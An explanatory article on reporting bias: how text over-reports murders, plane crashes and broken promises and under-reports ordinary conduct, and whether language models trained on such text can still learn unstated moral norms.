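# Reporting bias and unstated moral common sense in text corpora

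## Reporting bias: why frequency in text differs from frequency in the world

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens and how often text mentions it. People breathe all day but almost never write about it, while a single plane crash can fill newspapers for weeks. Counting sentences would therefore badly underestimate how common breathing is and badly overestimate how common plane crashes are. Researchers first encountered the problem when they tried to build databases of everyday knowledge by running programs over large collections of text. It now affects language models, which learn from much larger collections of the same kind.

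The gap between frequency in text and frequency in the world could matter for moral conduct, among other subjects. News and stories cover lies, betrayals and murders but mostly leave out kept promises, and few writers bother to state a rule that all their readers already accept. A model that learned about human conduct from text alone might end up with an odd picture of how common wrongdoing is, how grave it is, and what to assume about conduct that a text doesn't mention. Whether the text is skewed and whether models end up with such a picture are separate questions, and the evidence on the first is older and simpler.

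### How a language model learns from text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pre-training, the first phase of training a large language model, as practice at predicting what comes next given the opening of a document, such as a book, news article, piece of code or forum conversation. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Specifically, it reduces the average of −log p over all positions, where p is the probability the model gave that token.

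This measure, the average of −log p, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in its corpus. If the same opening words occur a hundred times, followed by "late" in seventy cases and "early" in thirty, the best probabilities are 0.7 for "late" and 0.3 for "early". In practice almost no long passage occurs twice, so a model has to generalise from similar passages, but the target stays the same. The procedure never compares these proportions with how often people are actually late.

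A model that has had only this kind of training is a base model. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report from Microsoft AI, describes a recent example. The company trained it on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers, news, code and other material. It used no text generated by language models in pre-training, and tried to remove such text from what it collected. A base model trained this way inherits human authors' habits about what is worth writing down. It also has no settled manner of its own, because this early training does, in Microsoft AI's words, "not specify how the model should behave".

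That happens in post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant with preferred conduct. Marks and colleagues explain that developers give the model dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust it to make helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies more probable and harmful or inaccurate ones less so. Microsoft AI did this with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The scores rewarded correct reasoning, successful use of software tools, and replies that people preferred and that met the company's safety standards. Some developers also write down their aims. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long description of the values and behaviour it wants, which it uses in training.

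It is unclear how much post-training changes what a base model has learned. Marks and colleagues hold that a base model can imitate many characters and that post-training mainly selects and refines one of them, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, a model could keep a distorted picture of ordinary human conduct even when the assistant behaves well, and a developer would have to look for it deliberately.

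### Why writers leave things out

Gordon and Van Durme named the problem in 2013 in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, a short paper for builders of knowledge-extraction systems. Those builders mostly assumed that the more often a claim appears in text, the more likely it is to be true. This is often correct. Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims such as "a person may have eyes", produced 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the reverse. But Gordon and Van Durme point out that, from the same texts, Knext extracted almost a million instances of the claim about eyes and fewer than 1,600 of the claim that a person may have a spleen. They also retell a story about Cyc, a database of common sense that people largely entered by hand. Cyc once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because every person from that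 time in the database was. The editors had introduced this bias through their choice of whom to include, without any text mining.

Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to the pressure on speakers and writers to be interesting and to be informative to people who already share their general knowledge.

The philosopher Paul Grice described the pressure to be informative in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which treats talk as a cooperative activity and sets out maxims that speakers generally follow. His maxim of quantity has two parts: "Make your contribution as informative as is required" and "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required." He compared this to getting help with a car repair, where someone who needs four screws expects to be handed four, rather than two or six. Lecture slides by Rudinger (2017) give a conversational example, in which someone who is asked "What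 are you doing?" can answer that she is reading a paper for class, while "Breathing, and occasionally blinking" would be true but useless.

Grice called the second half of the maxim disputable. He noted that saying too much might merely waste time, and that a separate maxim, "Be relevant", might already rule it out. But he also gave a reason to keep it, which is that hearers may suppose the extra information has some particular point. This explains why writers are so thoroughly silent about ordinary conduct. In the example that opens his discussion, A asks B how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and B replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison is true of nearly everyone who works in a bank, yet A will wonder whether B means that the friend is easily tempted or that his colleagues are treacherous. Stating the normal case suggests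 that it was in doubt, so a writer who wants readers to assume normal honesty does best not to mention it.

Gordon and Van Durme class interest as a psychological or social matter more than a linguistic one. Some topics attract people however rare they are. Later definitions of reporting bias sometimes leave interest out. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), for instance, attributes the discrepancy between text and world to writers rarely recording obvious events. This explains why text rarely mentions breathing, but not why car accidents get little coverage. A report that a particular car hit a particular tree would be informative, since no reader knows it in advance, but few people outside the driver's family would care to read it.

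### Five hypotheses

Gordon and Van Durme develop five hypotheses from these two pressures. The first is that the more expected something is, the less likely people are to make it the main point of an utterance. Nobody reports meeting a man with two legs or buying a book and then owning it. People do say "I crashed my car. It was totalled", because a crash leaves the extent of the damage open. Expected facts still get into text as background, as when someone writes "both my legs hurt" and takes it for granted that they have two. People also tend to leave out expected colours, so "green banana" is a likelier pair of words in text than "yellow banana" (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*).

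People report what they care about even when it is unsurprising, so reports of a forest fire in California cover the houses and the human deaths but leave out the chipmunks. Mentions of hair colour reflect both value and expectation. Brown hair is extremely common, yet writers still mention it, 594,997 times in the web text that Gordon and Van Durme used. Red hair is mentioned 382,989 times, far more than one would expect from the share of people who have it.

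However, people don't usually write about something just because it is rare. A scratch on the left bicep may be less common than a pregnancy, but it usually matters too little for anyone to mention.

Reporting bias also varies by genre. Sports pages over-report matches compared with crimes or business news, and a tabloid over-reports different things from a financial daily. The bias of a corpus therefore depends on its mix of sources, and a developer who changes the proportions of fiction, news and encyclopedias changes the bias too.

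The last hypothesis is that people hardly ever state their most basic knowledge, because they are born with it, acquire it by handling things before they can speak, or pick it up as part of learning the language. Examples include that solid objects keep their shape, that people cannot walk through walls, and that people do things for reasons, such as getting food or avoiding suffering. Gordon and Van Durme include the incompatibility of "good" and "bad" among the facts of language that people "hardly ever say".

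They support this with well-chosen examples but give measurements only for hair colour. Together, the hypotheses can also be made to fit a mismatch in either direction. If writers mention something more often than its frequency warrants, the explanation can be value or surprise; if less often, it can be triviality or expectation. The hypotheses would become testable if someone first rated events for surprise and value, then used those ratings to predict how often writers mention them.

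### What the counts show

Gordon and Van Durme measured reporting bias using two sets of counts. The web counts came from a Google collection, dating from around 2006, of word sequences drawn from about a trillion words of web text. The other counts were the number of times Knext had extracted a matching claim about a person from a different body of text, which included news, books, Wikipedia and weblogs.

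| Word or phrase | Web count | Web count as a multiple of "breathed" | Knext count |
|---|---|---|---|
| spoke | 11,577,917 | 16.0 | 372,042 |
| laughed | 3,904,519 | 5.4 | 179,395 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 | 3.9 | 16,890 |
| inhaled | 984,613 | 1.4 | 5,617 |
| breathed | 725,034 | 1.0 | 41,215 |
| hugged | 610,040 | 0.8 | 11,453 |
| blinked | 390,692 | 0.5 | 21,973 |
| was late | 368,922 | 0.5 | 31,168 |
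| exhaled | 168,985 | 0.2 | 4,052 |
| was on time | 23,997 | 0.03 | 14 |

A popular summary of these figures is that, going by text, people murder more than they breathe. Kamath and colleagues give a version of it when they say that "people murder" is a likelier word pair in text than "people breathe", citing Gordon and Van Durme among others. But Gordon and Van Durme counted single past-tense words, not this pair, and found "murdered" almost four times as often as "breathed". Counting one verb form is a crude way to measure how often text mentions a topic, because it leaves out "breathing" and "out of breath" but includes every retelling of an old murder case.

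The rest of the table further complicates the slogan, because text does report some everyday acts. "Spoke" is about four times as frequent as "murdered", and "laughed" is also more frequent. Speaking is ordinary, but writers often want to report what someone said. The ranking of murder and breathing also depends on the counting method, since the Knext column reverses it and puts breathing ahead by more than two to one. This reversal is also weak evidence, because Knext automatically discards claims about murder that lack a victim.

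The distortion is present whether murder or breathing is mentioned more often. Even in the Knext column, there are only about two and a half mentions of breathing for each mention of murder, which is still nowhere near the real ratio. The defensible claim is that, relative to how often each happens, murder is mentioned far too often and breathing far too rarely.

Lateness is the entry closest to everyday morals, since arriving on time means keeping a small promise. On the web, "was late" outnumbers "was on time" by fifteen to one. Some of that gap is spurious, because "it was late" usually refers to the hour. The program Knext counted only claims about people and found an even wider gap, 31,168 to 14, but Gordon and Van Durme warn that its filtering distorts the counts further.

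A corpus that over-reports murder can also over-report victory, because success is interesting too. Most races have at least as many losers as winners, yet "won the race" occurs 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times. Even for the Academy Awards, where a nomination is itself an honour, the phrase for winning is more than three times as frequent as the phrase for being nominated.

### Reporting rates

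A raw count mixes how often an event happens with how readily people write about it. The readiness is the event's reporting rate: the chance that someone writes about any one occurrence of it. One occurrence can also attract many mentions, so for counts like those above the useful version is the average number of mentions per occurrence, which may be larger than one. With that, the relation between text and world takes one line:

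T(e) = W(e) × R(e) ÷ Σ W(x) × R(x)

Here W(e) is the share of all events in the world that are of kind e, R(e) is the reporting rate of that kind, and T(e) is its share of all mentions in text. The sum runs over every kind of event x, including e. If all the reporting rates are equal they cancel, and T(e) equals W(e). A low rate therefore does no damage so long as it is low for everything; the distortion comes entirely from differences between rates. For two kinds of event, a and b, the formula reduces to

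T(a) ÷ T(b) = (W(a) ÷ W(b)) × (R(a) ÷ R(b))

Body parts show the bias clearly because their ratio in the world is known. Almost everyone has one head and one spleen, but in the web text "his", "her", "my" or "your" precedes "head" 18,907,427 times and "spleen" 47,216 times, a ratio of about 400 to 1. The races give a lower limit even without an exact ratio. If there are at least as many losers as winners, the phrase for winning has a reporting rate at least six times that of the phrase for losing.

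Crashes have been counted both in the world and in text. Gordon and Van Durme compared United States transport statistics for 2006 with web counts for phrases such as "car crash" and "plane accident". The shares and rates below follow from their figures.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Share of crashes | Mentions | Share of mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 97.7% | 1,748,832 | 66.7% | 0.40 |
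| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 2.3% | 269,158 | 10.3% | 2.65 |
| Airplane | 83 | 0.002% | 603,933 | 23.0% | 7,276 |

In these statistics, there was one plane crash for about every 52,000 car crashes. The reporting rate for plane crashes is about 18,000 times the rate for car crashes, so text contains roughly one mention of a plane crash for every three of a car crash. Someone who counted each mention as a separate crash would conclude that about a quarter of all crashes involve aircraft.

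The crashes in the table are from one country in one year, but web text from around 2006 also includes mentions of fictional crashes and crashes from earlier years and other countries. The figures therefore don't show that the average plane crash in 2006 prompted 7,276 mentions, and are useful only for comparing planes with cars. Even if the text covered a hundred times as many plane crashes as the table lists, and no additional car crashes, planes would still have about 180 times as many mentions per crash as cars.

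Part of the contrast also reflects the severity of the events. Gordon and Van Durme count any event in which a plane was damaged as a crash, but the crashes people write about at length are the fatal ones. Mention counts are a poor guide to frequency partly because they also reflect importance. Gordon and Van Durme think this is sometimes an advantage. In their example, a useful system told that John is a person should infer that he probably has a job and lives somewhere, and ignore the equally certain fact that he has skin cells.

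More text does not correct these proportions. The formula does not include corpus size, so ten times as much writing by people with the same habits has the same proportions. Kamath and colleagues make this argument about image captions. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a web-scale set of captioned images, actually express a spatial relation such as "left of", although any picture of two objects contains one. The word "black" alone occurs in 3.2%. A larger corpus does contain more mentions of rare topics in absolute terms, which may help a model learn that a thing exists.

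In principle, one could reverse the formula and divide each share of text by its reporting rate to recover frequencies in the world. Rudinger describes this task as inferring an unobserved world from observed text, but the reporting rates are usually unobserved too. Crashes and body parts are exceptions because their real frequencies are known, whereas nobody keeps a register of kept promises or lies. Text does offer indirect clues. In an example from Gordon and Schubert's *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*, "Bob hasn't slept in two days" implies that people normally sleep more often than that. Text also contains direct statements of fact, such as medical pages that give the normal number of breaths per minute. A model that uses such material could estimate real frequencies better than the raw proportions do. Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested this in *Do Neural Language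 Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* and found that the models partly corrected the bias and partly made it worse.

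## Which moral events people talk and write about

In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) asked 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada to report the moral and immoral acts they came across in daily life. They signalled each participant by smartphone at five random times a day for three days. At each signal, participants said whether in the past hour they had committed, been the target of, or witnessed a moral or immoral act, or had learned about one, for instance through gossip or social media. Participants could also answer "none of the above".

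The participants sent in 13,240 reports, of which 15.3% included a moral event and 13.6% an immoral one. They were more likely to report doing or receiving a moral act than an immoral one, but among acts they had only learned about, immoral ones were more than twice as common.

If good acts are at least as common as bad ones in direct experience, and bad acts are twice as common as good ones in what people hear, then a bad act is at least twice as likely to be passed on. This calculation is rough because people hear about acts from far beyond their own surroundings, so the two sets of events don't come from the same population. Participants may also have made their own conduct sound better than it was, although that would not explain why they reported receiving good acts more often than bad ones.

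The diaries probably understate good conduct too, because hardly anyone thinks to report ordinary restraint, such as not stealing from their employer. About half of all the events concerned care or harm, and the share was especially large among the good ones, which suggests that participants were recording acts of help more than routine honesty. The near-even totals therefore compare noticeable good deeds with noticeable bad ones and are not an estimate of how often people behave well.

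### How much talk is about morality

Moral talk seems to be much rarer than moral experiences, which Hofmann and colleagues called "surprisingly frequent". In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues reported three studies of how often Americans talk about morality. In the first, 581 people estimated that, on average, 21.5% of their daily conversations were about morality. The second used a phone app to record brief snippets of sound throughout the day from 542 people. Trained assistants read all 50,961 transcripts and found moral content in 4.7%. In the third, a language model trained on human labels classified 2.2% of 111,886 private Facebook posts as having moral content.

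Atari and colleagues attribute much of the gap between guesses and recordings to memory and self-image. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and they may like to think they often discuss serious matters. The guesses and recordings also use different units. A twenty-minute conversation with one moral remark counts as touching on morality, but the remark would appear in only one of many possible snippets, so some of the gap would remain even if everyone remembered perfectly.

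The recordings also came from groups that happened to be available, including breast cancer patients and their partners, recently separated adults, and people in a meditation trial. The human labellers agreed only moderately about which Facebook posts were moral. The exact percentages could easily differ elsewhere, and they must vary by genre. Advice forums, a source for some norm corpora, contain far more moral discussion than pages of holiday updates.

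The recordings and posts support the claim that moral talk is rare, but not the claim that reports of conduct lean towards wrongs. Their totals count all moral content together, including both praise for a kindness and complaints about a cheat. The evidence that reports lean towards wrongs comes from the diaries and from the newspaper studies below.

For a language model, the skew between reports of good and bad conduct is a bigger problem than the scarcity of moral content. If 2% of Microsoft AI's 30 trillion training tokens had moral content, that would be 600 billion tokens. This only gives a sense of scale, because nobody has shown that web text has the same share of moral content as Facebook posts. By the reporting-rate formula, the proportions of good and bad conduct are distorted only if the two are reported at different rates.

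### Promises kept and broken

An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose people make a million promises and break 1 in 100. They write about 1 in 10 of the broken promises, because a broken promise is a grievance and makes a story, but only 1 in 10,000 of the kept ones. The resulting text would cover 1,000 broken promises and 99 kept ones, although people kept 99% of their promises.

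| Invented example | Promises | Chance that someone writes about it | Written reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
| Kept | 990,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99 |

Of the 1,099 reports, 1,000 (about 91%) concern a broken promise. Even if every report were accurate, a reader who took them as a fair sample would conclude that people break about nine promises in ten, when they actually break one in a hundred.

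The result depends heavily on the ratio between the two reporting rates, which is 1,000 to 1 here. If broken promises were 99 times as likely to be reported as kept ones, half of the reports would concern broken promises. At 10 times, the share would be about 9%. A reader would still overestimate promise-breaking, but would correctly conclude that people keep most promises. Any claim about how badly text distorts moral conduct therefore needs an estimate of this ratio, and no estimate exists for private promises.

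The bias towards reporting broken election promises can be roughly estimated. *Newspapers focus at least twice as much on broken than on fulfilled promises* (Müller, 2020) examined more than 430,000 statements about political promises in 22 British, Irish, Canadian and Australian newspapers from 1979 to 2017. In all four countries, most statements, usually more than 90%, mentioned a promise without reporting whether politicians had kept it. When newspapers did report the outcome, they mentioned broken promises on average 2 to 2.5 times as often as kept ones. All 22 newspapers reported broken promises more often. The ratio was higher in tabloids, reaching 3.5 to 4 in *The Sun* and the *Daily Mirror*, and it grew over the period.

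Politicians keep more of their promises than this coverage suggests. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) compared the campaign programmes of parties in 12 countries with what governments later did. It counted only pledges specific enough to test, which excluded statements such as "we support fair treatment for all". Parties that entered government fulfilled 5,044 of their 8,547 pledges (59%) at least partly. In the United Kingdom the figure was 86%.

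With 59% of pledges kept, there are about 1.4 kept pledges for every broken one, yet newspapers mention 2 to 2.5 broken pledges for every kept one. A broken pledge is therefore roughly three to three and a half times as likely to be mentioned as a kept one. With the British rate of fulfilment and the same newspaper average, it would be 12 to 15 times as likely.

These estimates are rough because the two studies cover different years and only partly the same countries, and because Thomson and colleagues count a partly kept pledge as kept, while a journalist might call it broken. Newspapers also repeatedly cover a few famous pledges. Even so, the estimates are far below the thousandfold gap in the invented example. One likely reason is that governments employ people to publicise the promises they keep. Someone who returns a borrowed ladder on time has nobody to publicise it, so the gap may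 well be wider in private life, though nobody has measured it there.

### Crime in the news

News coverage of crime is the most familiar evidence that text over-reports wrongdoing. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares the number of deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with the coverage each cause received in the *New York Times*, in the *Washington Post* and on the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths and received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together received more than half of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times. The three outlets differed little in which causes they covered, despite their different political leanings.

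The figure of 43 includes coverage of attacks that killed nobody, so it overstates the coverage of murders alone. Acisu (2025) explains in the method note to *Does the news reflect what we die from?* that the search for homicide articles included words such as "assault", "shooting" and "violent crime". The terrorism search likewise included articles about conflicts abroad, while the death count covered only the 16 people whom terrorists killed in the United States that year. Narrower searches would give smaller ratios. The general pattern doesn't depend on the choice of newspapers, since Acisu found similar shares of coverage in a collection of more than 200 American news sources.

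Isch's *Death in the news* gives figures close to reporting rates. Using articles from several large American publishers between 1999 and 2020, he found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every 3 homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. Homicides thus got about a hundred times as many articles per death as heart disease. Changes in the number of deaths over time accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage.

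Comparing coverage of homicide and heart disease can't show that writers favour wrongdoing as such, because murder is also sudden, violent and rare. Plane crashes are heavily over-reported too, although usually nobody has committed a crime. Our World in Data explains the pattern mainly by novelty. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so the headline would be the same each morning, whereas each murder is a different story. The comparison of broken with kept promises is better evidence on whether writers favour wrongdoing, because both outcomes concern the same kind of act. The reason hardly matters for someone training a model, though, because the articles about murder are in the corpus either way.

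It is less clear that skewed coverage distorts what readers believe. Our World in Data cites a survey in which 33% of Americans who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely or never did. But people who live with more crime may follow that news more closely. Thorsten Pachur re-analyzed earlier studies and found, according to Technische Universität München, that people's overestimates and underestimates of a risk did not depend on whether the cause of death was dramatic. Deaths among the people they knew mattered more. Human readers can therefore check the news against their own lives, which a model trained only on text can't do.

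### What readers click on

Editors have a commercial reason to prefer bad news. The website Upworthy used to write several headlines for the same story, show them to different visitors at random and count the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering 53,699 headlines. Since each experiment used a single story, differences in clicks came from the wording, not the events.

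In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one more negative word meant about three extra clicks for every 10,000 times a headline was shown. That would be trivial for a single article, but a site that tests every headline and keeps the versions with the most clicks slightly favors negative words thousands of times.

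After publication, Matias (2024), who helped release the Upworthy archive, reported that 22% of its experiments might not have assigned visitors at random. He and his colleagues suspect that between June 2013 and January 2014 a storage system served everybody one version of a page for a while, then the next version. When Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those experiments, the results were nearly identical.

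The experiments are about negative words, which are a poor stand-in for transgressions. The most frequent negative words in the headlines were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which can also describe things that have nothing to do with morality, such as the weather. The experiments also measure which headlines readers choose, while a training corpus contains whatever writers publish, whether or not anyone clicks on it. The results help to explain why a news site might come to cover more wrongdoing, but they do not measure how much its coverage has changed.

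### Why positive words are still more common

Positive words slightly outnumbered negative ones even in Upworthy's headlines, at 2.83% of all words against 2.62%. Much larger studies of vocabulary have found the same tendency. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, collected the most frequently used words from 24 bodies of text in 10 languages, including books, news, social media, film subtitles and song lyrics. They paid native speakers to rate how each word made them feel, from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), with 5 as neutral. Across about five million ratings, the median word scored above neutral in all 24 collections, and the pattern was much the same for common and rare words.

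This seems to contradict the idea that text dwells on wrongdoing, and *Positivity of the English language* (2011), an earlier study of English alone, concludes that our stories and writings tend towards "prosocial communication". But the raters judged single words out of context, and a newspaper report of a fraud can contain many cheerful words if it describes a trusted friend, a happy marriage and a beautiful house. Dodds and colleagues warn that their result doesn't mean that every text is positive. When they scored *Crime and Punishment*, *Moby Dick* and *The Count of Monte Cristo* in stretches of 10,000 words, the scores rose and fell but only sometimes dropped below neutral. *Crime and Punishment* is about a man who commits murder, so a book can have a very dark plot even if its vocabulary is positive on average.

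Text can over-report wrongs even when most of the acts it describes are good. Suppose, in another invented example, that people do a hundred kind acts for every cruel one, and that a cruel act is twenty times as likely to be written about. Text would then contain five kind acts for every cruel one, and a reader who judged by the text would think cruelty about seventeen times as common as it is.

Positive words may also carry less detail about what people did. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, gives the example of trips to the dentist. Uneventful visits are alike and nobody dwells on them, while bad ones differ from one another and hold attention. If this applies to writing, a person might describe fifty decent colleagues by saying the office is friendly, then write a page about the one who stole. A model can learn much more about theft from that page than about decency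 from the word "friendly", even though "friendly" adds to the count of positive words.

Some wrongs also have a name when the corresponding good conduct has none. Rozin and colleagues studied 20 languages and found, according to a summary in The Psychologist, that words such as "murderer" and "accident" nearly always lacked a positive opposite. Where both words exist, the positive one is usually more prevalent. In *Bad Is Not Always Stronger Than Good*, Cohen and Vishkin compared pairs of opposites across 308 languages and found the negative concept more prevalent only for threats to existence, as with danger and safety. Comparisons of opposites can't include "murderer" in most languages, because they rarely have a word for someone who has never killed anyone.

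## Moral norms that go without saying

An unstated norm is one so widely shared that people rarely put it into words. Examples are the rules that people shouldn't kill, that guests shouldn't search their host's drawers, and that doctors shouldn't laugh at their patients' scars. Unstated norms raise a problem beyond the uneven reporting of good and bad acts, because a text can describe hundreds of acts without mentioning the rule that covers them.

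### What people do and what they approve of

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes two meanings of "norm". A descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. The two are easy to confuse because people often do what they approve of.

People widely disapprove of littering but still do it in some places. In a hospital car park, Cialdini and colleagues tucked a handbill under the windscreen wiper of each car and watched what 139 returning visitors did with it. When the floor was clean, 11% dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 41% when the researchers had covered the floor with wrappers, cups and cigarette butts. Littering was presumably no more acceptable on the dirty floor, but visitors there could see that other people did it. Some visitors had also watched a passer-by,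 who was working for the researchers, drop a handbill. Among these visitors, 6% littered on the clean floor and 54% on the dirty one. This wider gap fits the researchers' prediction that the passer-by would draw attention to the state of the floor.

Cialdini and colleagues also expected a single piece of litter on clean ground to reduce littering by drawing attention to the cleanliness. In an amusement park, the littering rate fell from 18% to 10%, but the difference could have been due to chance. FORRT's *Social Norms* describes a 2021 replication which confirmed that the state of the surroundings affects littering, but found that even one piece of litter can lead people to drop their own.

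A report of a transgression is good evidence about the injunctive norm but poor evidence about the descriptive one. Someone who learned about embezzlement from a thousand articles would know that people condemn it but would overestimate how many treasurers do it. A corpus could therefore be a decent guide to what people approve of even if it is a bad guide to how they behave.

### Why some norms stay unwritten

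Some norms are so obvious that stating them would inform no one, so under Grice's maxim of quantity people usually leave them unstated. A landlord who tells a new tenant not to burn the house down gives her no new information, and she may wonder why the landlord mentioned it. Writers do state such norms for readers who might not know them yet, such as children or new employees, so these norms are probably more common in parenting guides and staff handbooks than in novels.

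People follow other norms without noticing them. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had people breach such norms to detect the expectations that give commonplace scenes their "familiar, life-as-usual character" (quoted in University of Regina's *Sociology 319*). Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World* describes an exercise in which he asked students to spend between 15 minutes and an hour at home acting as if they were boarders. They were to be polite, avoid personal topics, use formal address and speak only when spoken to. Nine of the 49 students could not do it. The families of the others reacted with bewilderment, embarrassment or anger, and some asked whether the student was ill. Things returned to normal once the students explained, though most families were not amused.

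If anything, the students were too polite, and they hadn't broken any rule that an etiquette book would contain. They had breached a norm something like "treat your family as family", which few households say aloud. The norm doesn't appear in the reported reactions either. "Are you sick?" is a request for an explanation, and someone who read only that question would know that the student had done something strange but would have to infer the rule.

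Stating or questioning the gravest moral norms can seem absurd. In *Wittgenstein and Basic Moral Certainty*, the philosopher Nigel Pleasants (2009) bases this idea on Wittgenstein's remarks about G. E. Moore, who held up his hands before an audience and said he knew that they existed. Wittgenstein objected that people say "I know" when they can give grounds, and that Moore could offer no ground more certain than the hands themselves. Pleasants argues that people likewise can't sensibly assert, justify or doubt some moral convictions, but show by how they act that they hold them.

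Pleasants (2015), in *If Killing Isn't Wrong, Then Nothing Is*, takes as his main example the wrongness of killing an innocent person who threatens nobody. He says that if someone suddenly remarked in general conversation that it's wrong to kill people, we would worry about why they had said it. He finds philosophers' explanations of why killing is wrong almost as odd, for instance that it deprives the victim of a valuable future. When he reads these explanations to audiences, people tend to laugh, although the subject is murder and the explanations are true as far as they go.

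Pleasants's critics mainly dispute that such certainties are universal and that they resemble certainty about one's hands. Robert Brice argues that societies differ over who counts as innocent, or as a person, so people learn the conviction, and it is certain only within a particular way of life. Rummens points out that a murderer can break a norm he endorses, whereas someone who believes that people have no wings can't act against that belief by flying out of the window. Pleasants replies that moral certainty concerns what one should not do, so the murderer can act against it without losing it. He also holds that societies differ in the exceptions they allow and not in the underlying certainty. On his account, Germans under the Nazis still believed that killing is wrong but learned not to apply the belief to whole groups of people.

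Fairhurst (2019), in *Problems in Pleasants' Wittgensteinian Idea of Basic Moral Certainties*, replies that a certainty with so many exceptions and suspensions is hard to defend, and gives two cases of euthanasia in which a person could meaningfully doubt that killing an innocent human being is wrong. These cases count against the rule as Pleasants words it. They matter less for what gets into text, because a norm can go unstated in a society without being universal or beyond all doubt. As Pleasants observes in the earlier article, debate is nearly always about when killing is wrong and hardly ever about whether it is. One would therefore expect a corpus to contain much about euthanasia, abortion and war, and very little about why killing is wrong in ordinary cases.

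### Can a model learn a norm that nobody writes down?

It is tempting to conclude that language models must lack the most basic moral norms. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. People seldom write down the norms they share most widely.
2. A base model learns only from text.
3. A model can learn a norm from text only if the text states it.

It would follow that a base model doesn't learn the norms that people share most widely.

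Premise 1 is generally true but has large exceptions. Criminal codes and scriptures explicitly forbid murder and theft, and philosophers publish articles on why killing is wrong. A corpus of trillions of tokens probably contains many such passages. The premise holds better for the small rules of daily life that legislatures don't write into law, like the one Garfinkel's students broke.

Premise 2 is true of base models trained only on text. It doesn't extend to the finished assistant, since post-training can add norms that the corpus left out.

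The argument fails at premise 3. People may say nothing about a norm while everyone keeps it, but once someone breaks it, they blame, apologise and make excuses. "Sorry I'm late, the train broke down" doesn't state that people ought to be on time, but the apology and the excuse only make sense if they ought to. If a model in training has just processed a sentence about a guest who arrived an hour late, giving "sorry" a higher probability will improve its predictions. Doing the same after every arrival would make them worse, because people don't apologise for arriving on time. To predict well, the model has to separate acts that call for an apology from acts that don't, and that separation already contains much of the norm.

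This objection works only if somebody breaks the norm and somebody writes about it in a way that reveals the norm. A breach can produce puzzlement instead of a clear accusation, as it did in Garfinkel's families. An apology shows that an act was wrong but doesn't always show why. Someone who apologises for telephoning at midnight might regret the hour, the length of the call or what they said. Still, premise 3 is false as it stands. A true version would be that a model can learn a norm only if the norm leaves some trace in the text, but the conclusion doesn't follow from that version. How much a model learns depends on how many traces there are and how well it can use them.

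### Indirect evidence in text

Gordon and Van Durme looked for such traces of common sense in general. They proposed that programs that extract knowledge from text focus on four constructions that reveal what a writer takes for granted. Their examples concern physical or everyday facts, but each construction can also reveal a moral norm.

| Construction | Example from Gordon and Van Durme | Moral example | What the moral example implies |
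|---|---|---|---|
| Presupposition: the sentence takes a belief for granted | "I forgot the money to buy groceries" | "She forgave him for reading her diary" | Reading someone's diary is a wrong |
| Disconfirmed expectation: something expected did not happen | "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" | "He knocked her over and didn't even apologise" | People who knock someone over should apologise, and usually do |
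| Implicit denial: mentioning a fact suggests that it is unusual | "The tree had no branches" | "The club had a treasurer who stole" | Treasurers don't usually steal |
| Reference to an individual: a description used to pick someone out | "the man I met yesterday" | "the neighbour who keeps my spare key" | People may trust a neighbour with a key |

Presupposition can easily convey moral norms, because English has many expressions that presuppose a wrong. People can only forgive an act, or get away with it, if somebody thinks it was wrong. A writer who uses these expressions doesn't have to state the norm or even be thinking about it.

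A disconfirmed expectation is harder to interpret when it is moral. With a dropped glass, the expectation concerns only what usually happens. "He didn't even apologise" mixes what people usually do with what they ought to do, and these can differ. "He found a wallet full of cash but handed it in" praises the finder, which conveys the right injunctive norm, but it also suggests that people who find wallets usually keep them. Implicit denial has the same problem. A writer who mentions "an honest politician" approves of honesty and implies that most politicians lack it. A learner that took such sentences at face value could learn what is right but underestimate how often people do it.

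References to individuals are only partly free of reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme note that text contains many more references to a "plane that crashed" than to a "plane that landed", and "the man who robbed the bank" is surely a more common phrase than "the man who queued in it". They thought that none of the four constructions fully corrected for this bias.

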